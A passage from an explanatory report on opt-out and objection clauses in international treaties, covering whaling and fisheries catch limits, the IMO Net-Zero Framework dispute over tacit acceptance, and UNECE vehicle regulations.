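Other owners avoid strict ports altogether. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil, much of it Russian, can sail from a port whose government wants the oil sold to one whose government wants to buy it. The Paris MoU warns that ships working outside legitimate oversight pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, so its inspectors never board them. A tanker sailing from the Russian Baltic to India passes several member states this way. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, but Russia remains a full member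 of the Tokyo MOU and hosts its inspection database in Moscow. The link between that database and the Paris one is suspended.

Some of these ships use small registries with weak supervision, and others sail under false flags, claiming a registration that the named state never granted. Marine Link's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the Paris committee discussed the growing number of such ships in May 2026. The Tokyo committee had discussed the same problem in October 2025. A ship with a false flag has no government to accept or refuse amendments for it, so its owner is evading the whole system rather than using an opt-out.

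These tankers are still relevant because they show that a fleet can operate profitably without calling at strict ports. They can do so because sanctioned oil sells at a discount large enough to make up for the inconvenience. Few owners would give up European ports to save the cost of new lifeboats. More might do so if a rule added heavily to the cost of every voyage, especially if large exporting and importing states both objected to it. Ships trading only between those states would never face inspection by a state that had accepted the rule.

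## Objections as a way out of catch limits in whaling and fisheries

Governments seldom object to IMO amendments, but they have often objected to limits on catching whales and fish. The objection clauses work in much the same way as those in SOLAS and MARPOL, but here a government that objects gains an exemption from a catch limit.

### The whaling convention's objection clause

The 1946 whaling convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote. A Schedule to the treaty contains the detailed rules on protected species, hunting seasons, closed waters and catch limits. The IWC can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast (International Whaling Commission, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946).

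Under Article V(3), an amendment normally takes effect 90 days after the IWC notifies governments of it. If any government objects within those 90 days, the amendment is delayed for everyone by another 90 days, during which other governments may also object. The deadline for objecting is the end of this extra period or 30 days after the last objection received during it, whichever is later. If the last objection arrived on day 179, for example, the remaining governments would have until about day 209. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected, however many have. An objector stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

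When one government objects to a catch limit, the others get extra time to object. This protects governments that would accept the limit only if their competitors did. SOLAS has a single deadline, so a state that objects on the last day leaves the others no time to respond. But the extra time also allows one objection to lead to several more.

In 1951 Australia alone objected to a rule on sperm whales. According to the letters in *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, the objection delayed the rule by three months, while the year's other amendments took effect on 18 November. Later that decade, the IWC voted to keep the Antarctic limit at 14,500 blue-whale units, a measure that counted two fin whales or six sei whales as one blue whale. FCDO (1959) records that Norway, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union all objected. They were the only countries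 with factory fleets in the Antarctic, so the limit that took effect in January 1959 bound only countries that were not hunting there.

### The 1982 moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. It planned to reconsider by 1990, but the zero limits are still in place. According to the footnotes in the IWC's *The Schedule*, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected before the deadline. The moratorium took effect for all other members on 3 February 1983.

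Peru withdrew its objection that July. Statista reports that Japan withdrew its own in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, after the United States had threatened to end Japanese fishing in American waters. Japan then turned to Article VIII, which exempts whales killed for scientific research. It took 273 minke whales in the Antarctic under research permits in 1987/88, down from 1,941 under its objection the season before. American pressure therefore reduced the catch at first, but by 2005/06 Japan's research catch in the Antarctic had grown to 866 whales.

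Iceland had not objected in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. It left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium. In the reservation, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, it gained the exemption it had not claimed in 1982. This would not work under SOLAS, because a state that rejoins has to accept the treaty as amended.

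Japan could not reinstate its objection, because Article V(3) allows objections only in the months after an amendment. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

The catches in the table are sums from the IWC's list *Total catches since 1986*, which ends in 2018.

| State | Legal basis | Period | Whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection | 1986–1987 and 1993–2018 | 14,037 |
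| Soviet Union | Objection | 1985/86 and 1986/87 | 6,056 |
| Japan | Objection | 1985/86 to 1987 | 5,519 |
| Iceland | Reservation | 2006–2018 | 1,305 |

The three objectors killed 25,612 whales, 45 per cent of all those on the list, which also covers research and indigenous hunting. They killed nearly half of the 25,612 in the first two years. Russia still has the Soviet objection but has taken no whales under it since 1987, so Norway is the only state hunting under an objection. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, says Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, counting every legal route.

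Demand now limits the hunt more than the law does. Norway's whalers took 418 minke whales in 2026, of a national quota of 1,641 (Ekolist.cz, *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých*, 2026). Iceland's whalers stayed in port in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand for the meat was low, and resumed hunting in June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest*, 2026).

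### Cod, turbot and the European Community

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) sets quotas for the high seas off eastern Canada. Under its original convention of 1978, a member could object to a quota within 60 days without giving a reason. The European Community did so repeatedly from the mid-1980s and set higher quotas for its own fleets. Spain and Portugal, which both had large fleets in the area, joined the Community in 1986.

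Canada blamed these fleets for the decline of its fish stocks. The complaint had some merit, but Canada's own fishermen took far more of the northern cod, under quotas that Canada set itself. Canada had to close the northern cod fishery in 1992.

The worst dispute was over Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot. For 1995, NAFO set a total catch limit of 27,000 tonnes, of which Canada got 16,300 and the European Union 3,400. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that amount and every other fleet had caught its NAFO share, the total would have been 42,230 tonnes, 56 per cent over the limit.

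The EU's objection to its quota was lawful, so NAFO had no legal remedy. On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas, where Canada normally had no right to arrest foreign ships. Canada and the EU settled in April. The EU got a larger share of the catch than NAFO had given it and accepted stricter controls, including observers on its vessels. Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice, which decided in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction.

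### Tuna and drifting rafts in the Indian Ocean

Tuna gather under floating objects, so fishing companies release rafts with tracking buoys, called drifting fish-aggregating devices (FADs), and set their nets around them. The rafts also attract young tuna and other species that the crews do not want.

In February 2023 the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) voted to restrict drifting fish aggregating devices (FADs). Among other restrictions, the measure banned their use for 72 days in 2024. According to Agence Europe, eleven coastal states proposed it, and it passed in a secret ballot with 16 of 23 votes, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

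Members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) have 120 days to object to a measure, and if one does, the others get 60 more. A member that objects is exempt, and if more than a third object, the measure binds nobody, although members may still choose to apply it. The commission had 30 members, so 11 objections were enough to block Resolution 2023-02. The IOTC's *Status of Resolution 2023-02* (2023) lists 11 objectors: Comoros, Oman, Kenya, Seychelles, the Philippines, the EU, France for its overseas territories, Tanzania, Mauritius, Thailand and South Korea. The resolution failed on 8 August 2023, the day it was due to take effect.

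At most seven members had voted against the measure, so at least four of the objectors had voted for it or cast no vote.

The EU had the most to lose from the ban. Its fleet takes the largest share of the region's tuna catch and relies on drifting FADs, Mongabay (2023) reports. The EU's stated reason was that members should work together and exhaust all efforts to reach consensus, according to FiskerForum. It had also offered its own proposal, which covered both anchored and drifting FADs.

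EU shipowners took a different view when other countries objected. India, Oman, Somalia, Iran, Indonesia and Madagascar had objected to a 2021 plan to rebuild the yellowfin tuna stock. Europêche, which represents European fishing companies, appealed to their sense of responsibility and asked them to withdraw their objections.

Six objections were too few to block the yellowfin plan, but they weakened it. *The misuse of objections and the impact on sustainable fisheries management* (2023), by the Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF, estimates that yellowfin catches could reach about 440,000 tonnes a year. The estimated maximum sustainable catch was then 401,000 tonnes, which scientists later lowered to 349,000.

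The threat of an objection can also stop a measure before any vote. The same report lists several IOTC proposals that their sponsors withdrew, including one on boarding ships at sea that China had said it would object to. SeafoodSource notes that fisheries commissions usually seek consensus because members can opt out, and that strong conservation measures often become weaker in the process. A count of formal objections therefore understates the influence of objections.

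In May 2023 the European Union and Korea's *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (DFADs)* (2023) proposed a replacement, and the following year the IOTC adopted a new resolution, *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (FADs)* (2024).

### Why objecting pays in fisheries

Suppose ten states share a fish stock, and every tonne caught above the limit reduces their later catches by 1.5 tonnes in total. One state objects to the limit and takes an extra 1,000 tonnes. It keeps all of that and bears a tenth of the later loss, or 150 tonnes, so it gains 850 tonnes overall. The other nine lose 1,350 tonnes between them. If all ten object, each takes an extra 1,000 tonnes and later loses 1,500.

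A state that objects to a shipping rule saves its shipowners the cost of new equipment, but their ships still have to enter the ports of states that accepted the rule, where inspectors may disregard their certificates. Fishing boats from a state that objects to a catch limit can avoid such ports by landing their catch at home.

A state that objects to a catch limit does better when other states comply, because they leave more fish for it to catch. In shipping, an objection becomes less useful as more states accept the rule, because more ports then enforce it.

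Some objections are not purely commercial. Norway's whalers now take about a quarter of their quota, so the government probably keeps its objection as much on principle as for commercial reasons. The landlocked Czech Republic, which has no whalers, objected to four successive sets of Schedule amendments that mainly updated the dates of the whaling seasons. It later withdrew the first three objections, which suggests a problem with domestic procedure like Finland's at the IMO.

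### Objectors who face trade and landing controls

If access explains the difference, governments should object less to fishing rules when they would lose access to a market or a port by objecting. Japan's withdrawal of its objection to the whaling moratorium in the 1980s fits this, because the United States could threaten to stop Japan's fleet from fishing in American waters.

Trade controls are poorly suited to whale meat itself. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, bans commercial trade in several whale species, but Statista notes that Norway, Iceland and Japan have opted out of several of these bans through reservations. They can use these reservations to sell meat from whales caught under opt-outs from catch limits.

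Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic is a harder test, because boats catch large quantities of it for export as well as for sale at home. In 2026 Russia raised its own mackerel quota to 67,548 tonnes. SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* reports that the regional commission responded in June by limiting Russia to 1,495 tonnes in international waters, about 2% of that quota. The commission also forbade its members to help Russian vessels fish for mackerel. The ban could make each trip more expensive, but Russia has its own ports and a large market at home, so the commission has less power over Russian trawlers than European ports have over a Liberian tanker.

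Landing controls may also fail to stop fish caught under an objection, because port officials usually check whether a boat caught its fish legally, and an objector's catch is legal as long as it stays within the objector's own quota. A fisheries commission would need a rule like the SOLAS one on objectors' certificates, allowing ports to refuse fish caught above the common limit even if the flag state had objected to that limit.

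Private buyers can sometimes press fleets to keep to catch limits when ports cannot. The Global Tuna Alliance report warns that catches above the agreed limit for skipjack tuna may lead some fisheries to lose the Marine Stewardship Council's sustainability label, which supermarkets look for. This pressure mainly affects fleets that sell to those supermarkets.

### Making objectors give reasons

Some newer fisheries treaties still let a state object to a decision, but usually only on the grounds that the decision breaks the treaty or the law of the sea, or that it "unjustifiably discriminates" against that state.

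| Body | Grounds for objecting | What the objector must do instead | Who reviews the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling commission (1946) | Any | Nothing | Nobody |
| Indian Ocean tuna | Any | Nothing | Nobody |
| Northwest Atlantic, as amended | Must say whether the measure breaks the treaty or discriminates | Describe its alternative measures | A panel, if the objector or a majority of members wants one |
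| South Pacific (2009) | Illegality or discrimination only | Adopt measures equivalent in effect, from the same date | An independent panel, automatically |
| North Pacific (2012) | Illegality or discrimination only | Adopt measures equivalent in effect, from the same date | The members, with at least two outside experts, if any member asks |

The duty to adopt an equivalent measure probably matters most. It requires a South Pacific objector to have another limit in place from the day the commission's limit takes effect, whereas an objector under the whaling convention has no international limit.

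If a quarter or fewer of its members object to a measure, the Atlantic tuna commission tells the objectors that their objections have no effect unless they reaffirm them within 60 days. This gentler method filters out objections that governments made without much conviction.

The western Pacific tuna commission, set up under a treaty of 2000, went furthest by giving its members no right to object. A member that voted against a decision or missed the meeting can ask a panel to review it, on the same two grounds. If the panel upholds the decision, it binds everyone. But no member has to apply the decision during the review, so one complaint can delay it for all.

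In 2007, NAFO's members adopted a reform that restricted their right to object by a simple letter. Changes to the convention itself needed formal acceptance, so the amended convention entered into force only in May 2017, and members kept the unrestricted right until then.

### What the review panels decided

In 2013, Russia became the first member to test the South Pacific objection system. The commission had limited that year's catch of jack mackerel, a badly depleted fish, to 360,000 tonnes and based each member's share on its 2010 catch. Russia received no share because the other members did not trust its figures. It had reported catching 41,315 tonnes in 2010, when the *Lafayette* was the only vessel it had authorised. French inspectors in Tahiti had found no fishing gear on board, and Peru's records showed that Peruvian boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the ship.

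Russia objected and set itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes. In its *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013), the SPRFMO Review Panel agreed that giving Russia no share was unjustifiable discrimination. It also found that Russia's own limit was not equivalent to the commission's, because the extra fish would in practice come out of other members' shares. The panel recommended that Russia start fishing only when the total catch looked likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total reached that figure. The panel issued its findings 77 days after Russia objected.

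Ecuador objected in 2018, and later panels cite the case as support for the commission's wide discretion in dividing the catch. Two years later, the commission agreed on a share for Ecuador without changing the other members' percentages.

In February 2023 the commission raised the total limit by 20 per cent but cut most members' percentage shares by about 7.9 per cent each, to make room for Chile and three newcomers. The vote was 13 to 3. Russia and China objected, but China withdrew its objection before the hearing. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) found nothing unlawful in the new shares and no proof that they treated Russia worse than others, but it found discrimination in the procedure. Members had negotiated for only five days over shares meant to last ten years. Three of the six members that fished for jack mackerel on any scale had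 voted against the result, while most of the members that voted for it had no catch to lose.

The commission's formula gave Russia a catch about 10.5 per cent larger than in 2022, and Russia had claimed 20 per cent more. The panel judged that a 15 per cent increase would be equivalent.

Both panels agreed that Russia had been discriminated against, but recommended less fish than it had claimed. Both also protected the total catch limit, which matters most for the stock. The 2023 result, however, rewarded Russia for keeping up its objection. China had taken the same percentage cut but dropped its objection, so it was left with the smaller increase.

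The available figures suggest that governments object less often when they have to give reasons. The South Pacific commission, which requires reasons, appears to have received four objections between 2013 and 2023, while two measures at the IOTC, which does not require them, drew 17. The gap may have other causes, however, since the IOTC has roughly twice as many members and its disputes were over an ocean's tuna rather than a single species.

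### Do opt-outs keep states inside?

Defenders of opt-outs argue that a state that cannot opt out of a rule will leave the treaty, and that a member exempt from one rule is better than a non-member exempt from all of them. Whaling offers some support for this. Norway and Russia kept their objections and are still in the IWC, while Iceland left without ever having objected and Japan left after withdrawing its objection. Norway's catches appear in the IWC's records every year, and other members can question them.

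Japan's exit also had a benefit. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission* notes that Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic ended when it left. Japan had used the convention's research exemption there for three decades.

Critics reply that a state's continued membership means little if it can refuse the most important rule. A panel of fisheries experts led by Michael Lodge argued in 2007 that a member that rejects a commission's conservation measures should have no more access to the fish than a non-member.

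Negotiators have generally sided with defenders of the right to object. Canada first proposed that NAFO drop the right, but members considered it essential. The chair of the South Pacific talks began with a draft modelled on the western Pacific treaty, which has no right to object, and ended up with a restricted one. The western Pacific treaty is also the best evidence against the defenders. Japan and South Korea voted against it in 2000, when the lack of a right to object was one of the main disputes, but both later joined. The region has some of the world's richest tuna grounds, many of them in the waters of Pacific island states, so a fishing nation had too much to lose by staying out.

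## What counts as technical: the dispute over a carbon price for ships

A government that stays silent on a new standard for fire pumps gives up little, because it accepted the aim of fire safety when it joined SOLAS. Its silence is harder to treat as consent if an amendment contains a new political commitment. The IMO Net-Zero Framework, a plan to limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships and charge those that exceed the limits, mixes technical rules with new commitments. Governments approved a draft in April 2025 but had not adopted it by December 2026, partly because they disagreed about whether silence should count as acceptance.

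### The fuel standard, the payments and the fund

The framework would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which according to IMO produce over 85 per cent of shipping's greenhouse gas emissions. Each ship would have to keep its fuel intensity below limits that tighten every year. Fuel intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of energy the ship uses, including emissions from producing the fuel. The current average is 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule.

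The draft sets two yearly limits, a Base Target and a stricter Direct Compliance Target. A ship that misses the Base Target can use credits from a cleaner ship or from its own earlier years. Otherwise it must buy "remedial units" by paying into a new IMO Net-Zero Fund. Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) gives the price as $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At that price, a ship 1,000 tonnes over the Base Target with no credits would owe $380,000 for that excess.

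The fund would reward ships that use fuels with almost no emissions. It would also pay for research, training and infrastructure in developing countries, and help states that suffer from higher transport costs. A governing board would run it and report to the Marine Environment Protection Committee.

IMO says this is not a global carbon tax, because ships would pay only if they exceeded the limits and no money would go to national treasuries. The United States calls it a tax. Either way, some shipowners would have to pay into an international fund, which no earlier MARPOL rule has required.

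Annex VI was the obvious place for the new rules because it already covered air pollution and energy efficiency. Amending it also avoided waiting for states to ratify a new treaty. In August 2024, Bahamas, Liberia and ICS's *Revised draft amendments to MARPOL Annex VI* (2024) proposed a fuel standard and an emissions price together, in a form its sponsors called "readily implementable". The committee's draft became a new Chapter 5. Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from MEPC 83* gives the original timetable as adoption in October 2025 and entry into force on 1 March 2027.

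### From approval to a new outline

| Date | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | The committee approved the draft | 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions |
| 15 October 2025 | The United States proposed explicit acceptance | None |
| 17 October 2025 | The committee adjourned its extraordinary session for a year | 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions |
| 27 April to 1 May 2026 | Governments discussed rival proposals | None on the framework |
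| 30 November to 4 December 2026 | Governments put off adoption again and agreed to negotiate from a new outline | None on the framework |

Support for the framework in April 2025 was weaker than the vote suggests. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, notes that many states with strong views had abstained and that the United States was absent. The American government campaigned against the framework over the summer. On 10 October, four days before the session meant to adopt it, three cabinet members said they were considering visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions against its supporters.

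On the second day of that session, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance, which MARPOL allows for an annex amendment if the committee chooses it at adoption. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that most states that spoke, including Denmark, Canada and Kenya, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. India called the existing system crucial. China had supported the framework the day before but now seemed to favour explicit acceptance.

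The chair sent the matter to a drafting group, which produced a text containing both options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register. The committee never chose between them. BIMCO reports that the committee was close to voting on the procedure when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn.

ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026) counts 15 states that voted for the draft in April and for adjournment in October, including China, India and Panama. Another ten that had supported the draft, including Greece and Japan, abstained in October. If five of the 15 had voted against adjournment, the motion would have failed by 54 to 52. India's position suggests that some states wanted more time but did not share the American view of the procedure.

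Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework in spring 2026. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026) records proposals ranging from adopting the draft unchanged to removing the price. Japan suggested dropping what it called the "global carbon tax" and revising the fuel targets. Argentina and others wanted to link the targets to the market's actual use of low-carbon fuel.

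Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the United States State Department listed Liberia and Panama among its partners in getting rival proposals considered. Liberia had co-sponsored the 2024 proposal for an emissions price. Despite the rival proposals, the approved draft remained the main text for negotiation.

A working group in late November also ended without an agreed text. Researchers at University College London found that most states that spoke there still backed the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). The committee then continued its regular session on 4 December, the day reserved for adopting the framework.

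That session produced a three-page outline, which Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez described as "not agreed text". According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two limits with one that would later split into two, and leaves the figures open. It would also let shipowners invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund. Because owners could earn a return on these projects, some might profit from missing a target. Tonga complained that the outline merely delayed the main arguments until the next session.

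Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030. Gao reports that talks in April 2027 will cover a new legal text based on the outline, rather than the draft approved in 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), the committee will meet on 8 April and again from 11 to 14 October, and the extraordinary session could resume the following week. If it adopted the rules that week, they could enter into force in late February 2029 at the earliest under tacit acceptance. The 2029 date therefore seems to assume tacit acceptance, because nobody can predict when two thirds of the parties will ratify.

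### The amendments caught up in the dispute

The October text revised the whole of Annex VI, so it also contained changes that few governments opposed, which BIMCO called "hostage" amendments. These covered the North-East Atlantic emission control area, tests for engines with several operating modes, and data on ships' fuel use.

IMO circulated them separately on 24 October 2025, a week after the adjournment, and the committee adopted them in May 2026 under tacit acceptance. The dispute delayed their planned entry into force by six months.

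One of these amendments, less routine than the others, would give parties access to fuel data that identify individual ships. Russia wanted access to require the flag state's consent. The committee added a paragraph that lets a government require its express approval before its ships' data go into the database. A state can therefore accept the amendment but exempt its own ships from that part of it.

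The United States reserved its position, complaining that the committee had written this paragraph after the drafting group finished and without the required notice. Russia did the same over the emission control area, but neither statement counts as a formal objection.

### Three meanings of "technical"

MARPOL does not limit annex amendments to technical matters. *The Legality of Revenue Disbursement from an Economic Measure* (Sheeran, 2024) explains that Article 16 requires an amendment to relate to the substance of its annex and be consistent with the convention's articles. But governments rely on the idea of a technical rule when they argue about which amendments they should be able to approve by staying silent, and they do not all mean the same thing by "technical".

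The simplest definition is that any rule in a technical annex is technical. This is easy to apply but doesn't settle what should count as technical, because a committee could make any rule technical by putting it in an annex.

Under a second definition, a rule is technical if it concerns a subject such as a ship's construction, equipment or fuel. The fuel intensity limit clearly qualifies. The 2004 security rules for ports fit less well, but governments used tacit acceptance for them too.

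A third definition depends on the kind of decision governments are making. Under it, a rule is technical if governments have already agreed on its purpose and on who is responsible for meeting it, and only need to update the details as evidence and equipment change. An amendment is more than technical if it creates a new institution or decides which countries should receive money. This definition is the most useful for judging consent because it shows how far the new rule departs from what a state accepted when it joined.

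A rule's cost does not determine whether it is technical in this third sense. A sulphur limit can cost shipowners a lot, but they spend the money on cleaner fuel or equipment. Under the framework, governments would also have to decide how to distribute money collected from ships. Burchill and Eestermans (2026) argue in *The IMO Net Zero Framework and the Challenges of Fragmentation* that the details are therefore "not merely a technical issue".

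| Part of the framework | Closest earlier rule | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel intensity limit | Annex VI's limit on sulphur in fuel | It counts emissions from producing the fuel |
| Payment for excess emissions | None in MARPOL | A ship can comply by paying |
| Net-Zero Fund | Oil spill compensation funds, set up by separate treaties | It would support projects and countries well beyond the ships that pay |

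The fuel limit is technical under all three definitions. The payment is borderline. Its defenders can call it a flexible way to enforce the limit, since a ship that could not find clean fuel would otherwise be in breach. The fund is the hardest part to describe as an update to existing rules.

### The case for explicit acceptance

Some governments argue that a charge on emissions goes beyond what MARPOL covers. The United Arab Emirates pointed out that governments had created the oil spill compensation funds through a separate process, and said that the Net-Zero Fund needed its own treaty too. The Cook Islands, which supports the framework, also thinks the fund needs a separate treaty. By November 2026 several delegations were arguing that Annex VI could not contain any compulsory contribution, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

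If this argument is right, however, explicit acceptance would not solve the problem, because an amendment that falls outside the scope of Annex VI remains outside it even if governments expressly accept it. The argument supports a separate treaty, as the Emirates proposed, rather than the American request to use MARPOL's slower procedure.

The United States and Saudi Arabia said that explicit acceptance was appropriate because governments disagreed so deeply about the framework. This argument supports the American request more directly. Twenty-four states abstained in April 2025. Under tacit acceptance, any of them that were parties to Annex VI would become bound unless they objected, even if they had abstained because they were undecided.

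Governments would also be accepting a fund before they knew exactly how it would work. LISCR notes that, under the October text, later guidelines would set out how to spend the money and who would allocate it. The committee normally takes such decisions by simple majority, and the parties would not have the right to object that they have with an amendment. Sheeran cites a World Bank estimate that pricing shipping emissions could raise at least $1 trillion by 2050, although the framework would probably raise less because it charges only for emissions above the limits.

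The right to opt out is also less useful against a carbon price than against most shipping rules. Suppose Argentina were bound by Annex VI and objected to the framework. Its own ships might escape the charge in some ports, but foreign ships carrying its grain would still pay and could pass on the cost. Several governments raised this concern about countries that export cheap farm goods to distant markets. Requiring explicit acceptance would help these countries only by delaying the price or preventing it from taking effect, since it would not protect them once enough other states had accepted.

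### The case for tacit acceptance

Supporters of tacit acceptance said that the IMO had used it for more than 50 years and that nobody had questioned its use for the framework until the October session. This is a strong argument against changing the procedure at the last minute, but weaker evidence that the procedure suits a carbon price, because BIMCO, which wants to keep tacit acceptance, concedes that the framework is unlike what MARPOL normally contains.

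The legal argument for using MARPOL is better. According to BIMCO, the IMO's legal division advised that the parties could use MARPOL if they chose to. Sheeran, who works for the climate campaign group Opportunity Green, reaches a similar conclusion. The main purpose of the price is to cut emissions from ships, which relates to the substance of Annex VI, and raising revenue is secondary. Opponents can reply that this depends on how governments use the money. The Cook Islands said in 2026 that raising revenue had increasingly dominated the discussions.

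Sheeran's interpretation seems more persuasive for the fuel limit and the payment. The case for it is less certain for a fund that spends money outside shipping, although Article 16 sets a broad test and gives the parties wide discretion to decide what meets it.

Shipowners and fuel producers also need to know when the rules will start. The draft set fixed dates, beginning soon after the shortest period tacit acceptance allows. BIMCO warned that under explicit acceptance some of these dates might pass before the rules entered into force, leaving it unclear whether the requirements applied retroactively. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, said the uncertainty could last "years or decades", a credible warning given the IMO's experience with SOLAS 1960.

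Explicit acceptance would also make the framework easier to block. The framework would then need acceptances from 76 of Annex VI's 114 parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage. The parties have about 97 per cent of that tonnage, so states with just over 47 per cent could prevent entry into force by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, states with at least 50 per cent would have to object. These figures conflict with what Sapphire Ross of Opportunity Green told ENGINE, which was that explicit acceptance might reduce the risk of a single blocking coalition.

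It would also give opponents more time to pressure individual governments. The United States could threaten each supporter with sanctions or port fees until it had sent its acceptance.

As a compromise, governments could put the fuel limit in Annex VI and create the fund by a separate treaty. Many supporters regard the two as inseparable, because the fund is meant to help poorer countries bear the cost of the limit. If the fund's treaty failed to attract ratifications, those countries would have to bear that cost unaided.

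### The 2011 efficiency rules and other precedents

Governments had already used tacit acceptance for disputed climate rules. In July 2011 the committee adopted a new Chapter 4 of Annex VI, which set minimum energy efficiency standards for new ships and entered into force on 1 January 2013. The rules applied to new ships of at least 400 gross tonnage, according to the *MEPC 62 Brief* (2011) by ABS, an American company that surveys ships.

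Saudi Arabia challenged adoption and forced a vote, which supporters won 49 to 5 with two abstentions, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2011). China, Brazil, Chile and Kuwait also voted against. India and South Africa wanted to stop or postpone the rules but had not joined Annex VI, so they could not vote.

This precedent weakens the claim that deep disagreement always calls for explicit acceptance, and makes it hard to argue that greenhouse gases have no place in Annex VI. But only 9 per cent of the votes cast in 2011 were against, compared with 20 per cent when the committee approved the Net-Zero Framework. The 2011 rules also required builders to meet efficiency standards, without charging anyone for emissions or creating a fund.

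The 1992 protocol on oil pollution, another IMO treaty, is a closer precedent for financial obligations. It allows tacit acceptance of higher liability limits, but states knew the largest possible increase when they ratified it. The framework's prices would apply until a scheduled review, and IMO's explanation gives no maximum after that. A cap would let governments judge the largest charge they might be accepting, though it would not settle who controls the fund.

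### Why the dispute never reached the objection stage

Determined opponents have good reason to act before an amendment is adopted. At that stage, slightly more than a third of the parties voting can defeat it, and opponents avoid the trouble their ships might face in foreign ports if they objected later.

Adjournment needed a majority, a larger share of the vote than blocking adoption, but it attracted governments that did not want to vote against the framework itself. More states could also vote on it. In October 2025, 127 states voted or abstained, but Annex VI had only 108 parties at the time, so at least 19 of those states could not have voted on adoption.

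Supporters might have lost the adoption vote anyway. Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, so if only the 49 parties that voted against adjournment had supported the framework, 25 votes against would have defeated it. Some states that abstained or voted to adjourn might also have supported it, so the result cannot be known.

Because the parties never adopted the framework, no government has had to decide whether to object to it or accept it by silence. Meanwhile, other authorities have introduced their own charges. The EU has applied its emissions trading scheme to shipping since 2024, and Burchill and Eestermans report that Djibouti and Gabon also put a carbon price on ships calling at their ports. The EU uses its revenue for its own decarbonisation, and governments outside the EU have no vote on its rules.

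## Vehicle regulations and automated driving under the UNECE agreement

Governments in Geneva were using tacit acceptance to approve rules for automated driving software while governments at the IMO argued over whether it could be used to approve a carbon price. The vehicle rules are made under a 1958 agreement of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body whose vehicle rules now also apply in countries such as Japan, South Africa and New Zealand. The commission's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations prepares and votes on the rules.

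The technical detail is in the agreement's UN Regulations, now numbered up to 185. Each covers one subject, such as tyres or braking, and a party can choose which ones to apply. Under the agreement's text (United Nations, 2016), a party that applies a Regulation may keep its own national rules, as long as it also accepts products that other parties have approved under that Regulation.

Governments approve a type of vehicle or part rather than each individual vehicle or part. A manufacturer submits the type to one party's approval authority, which checks it against the Regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that every product it makes under the approval is identical to the approved type. Under mutual recognition, all other parties applying the Regulation must let the product onto their markets without further tests or paperwork.

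### How a party can refuse

A new Regulation needs four fifths of the votes cast, at a meeting attended by at least half of the parties. The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties, which have six months to object. If more than one fifth object, the Regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force for every party that has not declined it.

An amendment requires the same majority and six-month period, but only the parties applying the Regulation vote and are counted. Once adopted, it binds all of them, including those that objected.

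| Type of change | What one party can do | Effect of its refusal |
|---|---|---|
| New Regulation | Object | Exempts the party and counts towards blocking |
| New Regulation | Agree, but give notice that it will not apply it | Exempts the party without helping to block |
| Amendment to a Regulation it applies | Object | Counts towards blocking, but gives no exemption |
| Amendment to a Regulation it applies | Stop applying the whole Regulation | Frees the party after one year's notice |
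| Change to the agreement itself | Object | Blocks the change for everyone |

A party can decline a Regulation on automated driving, but if it accepts the Regulation, it cannot decline individual later amendments, as it could under SOLAS.

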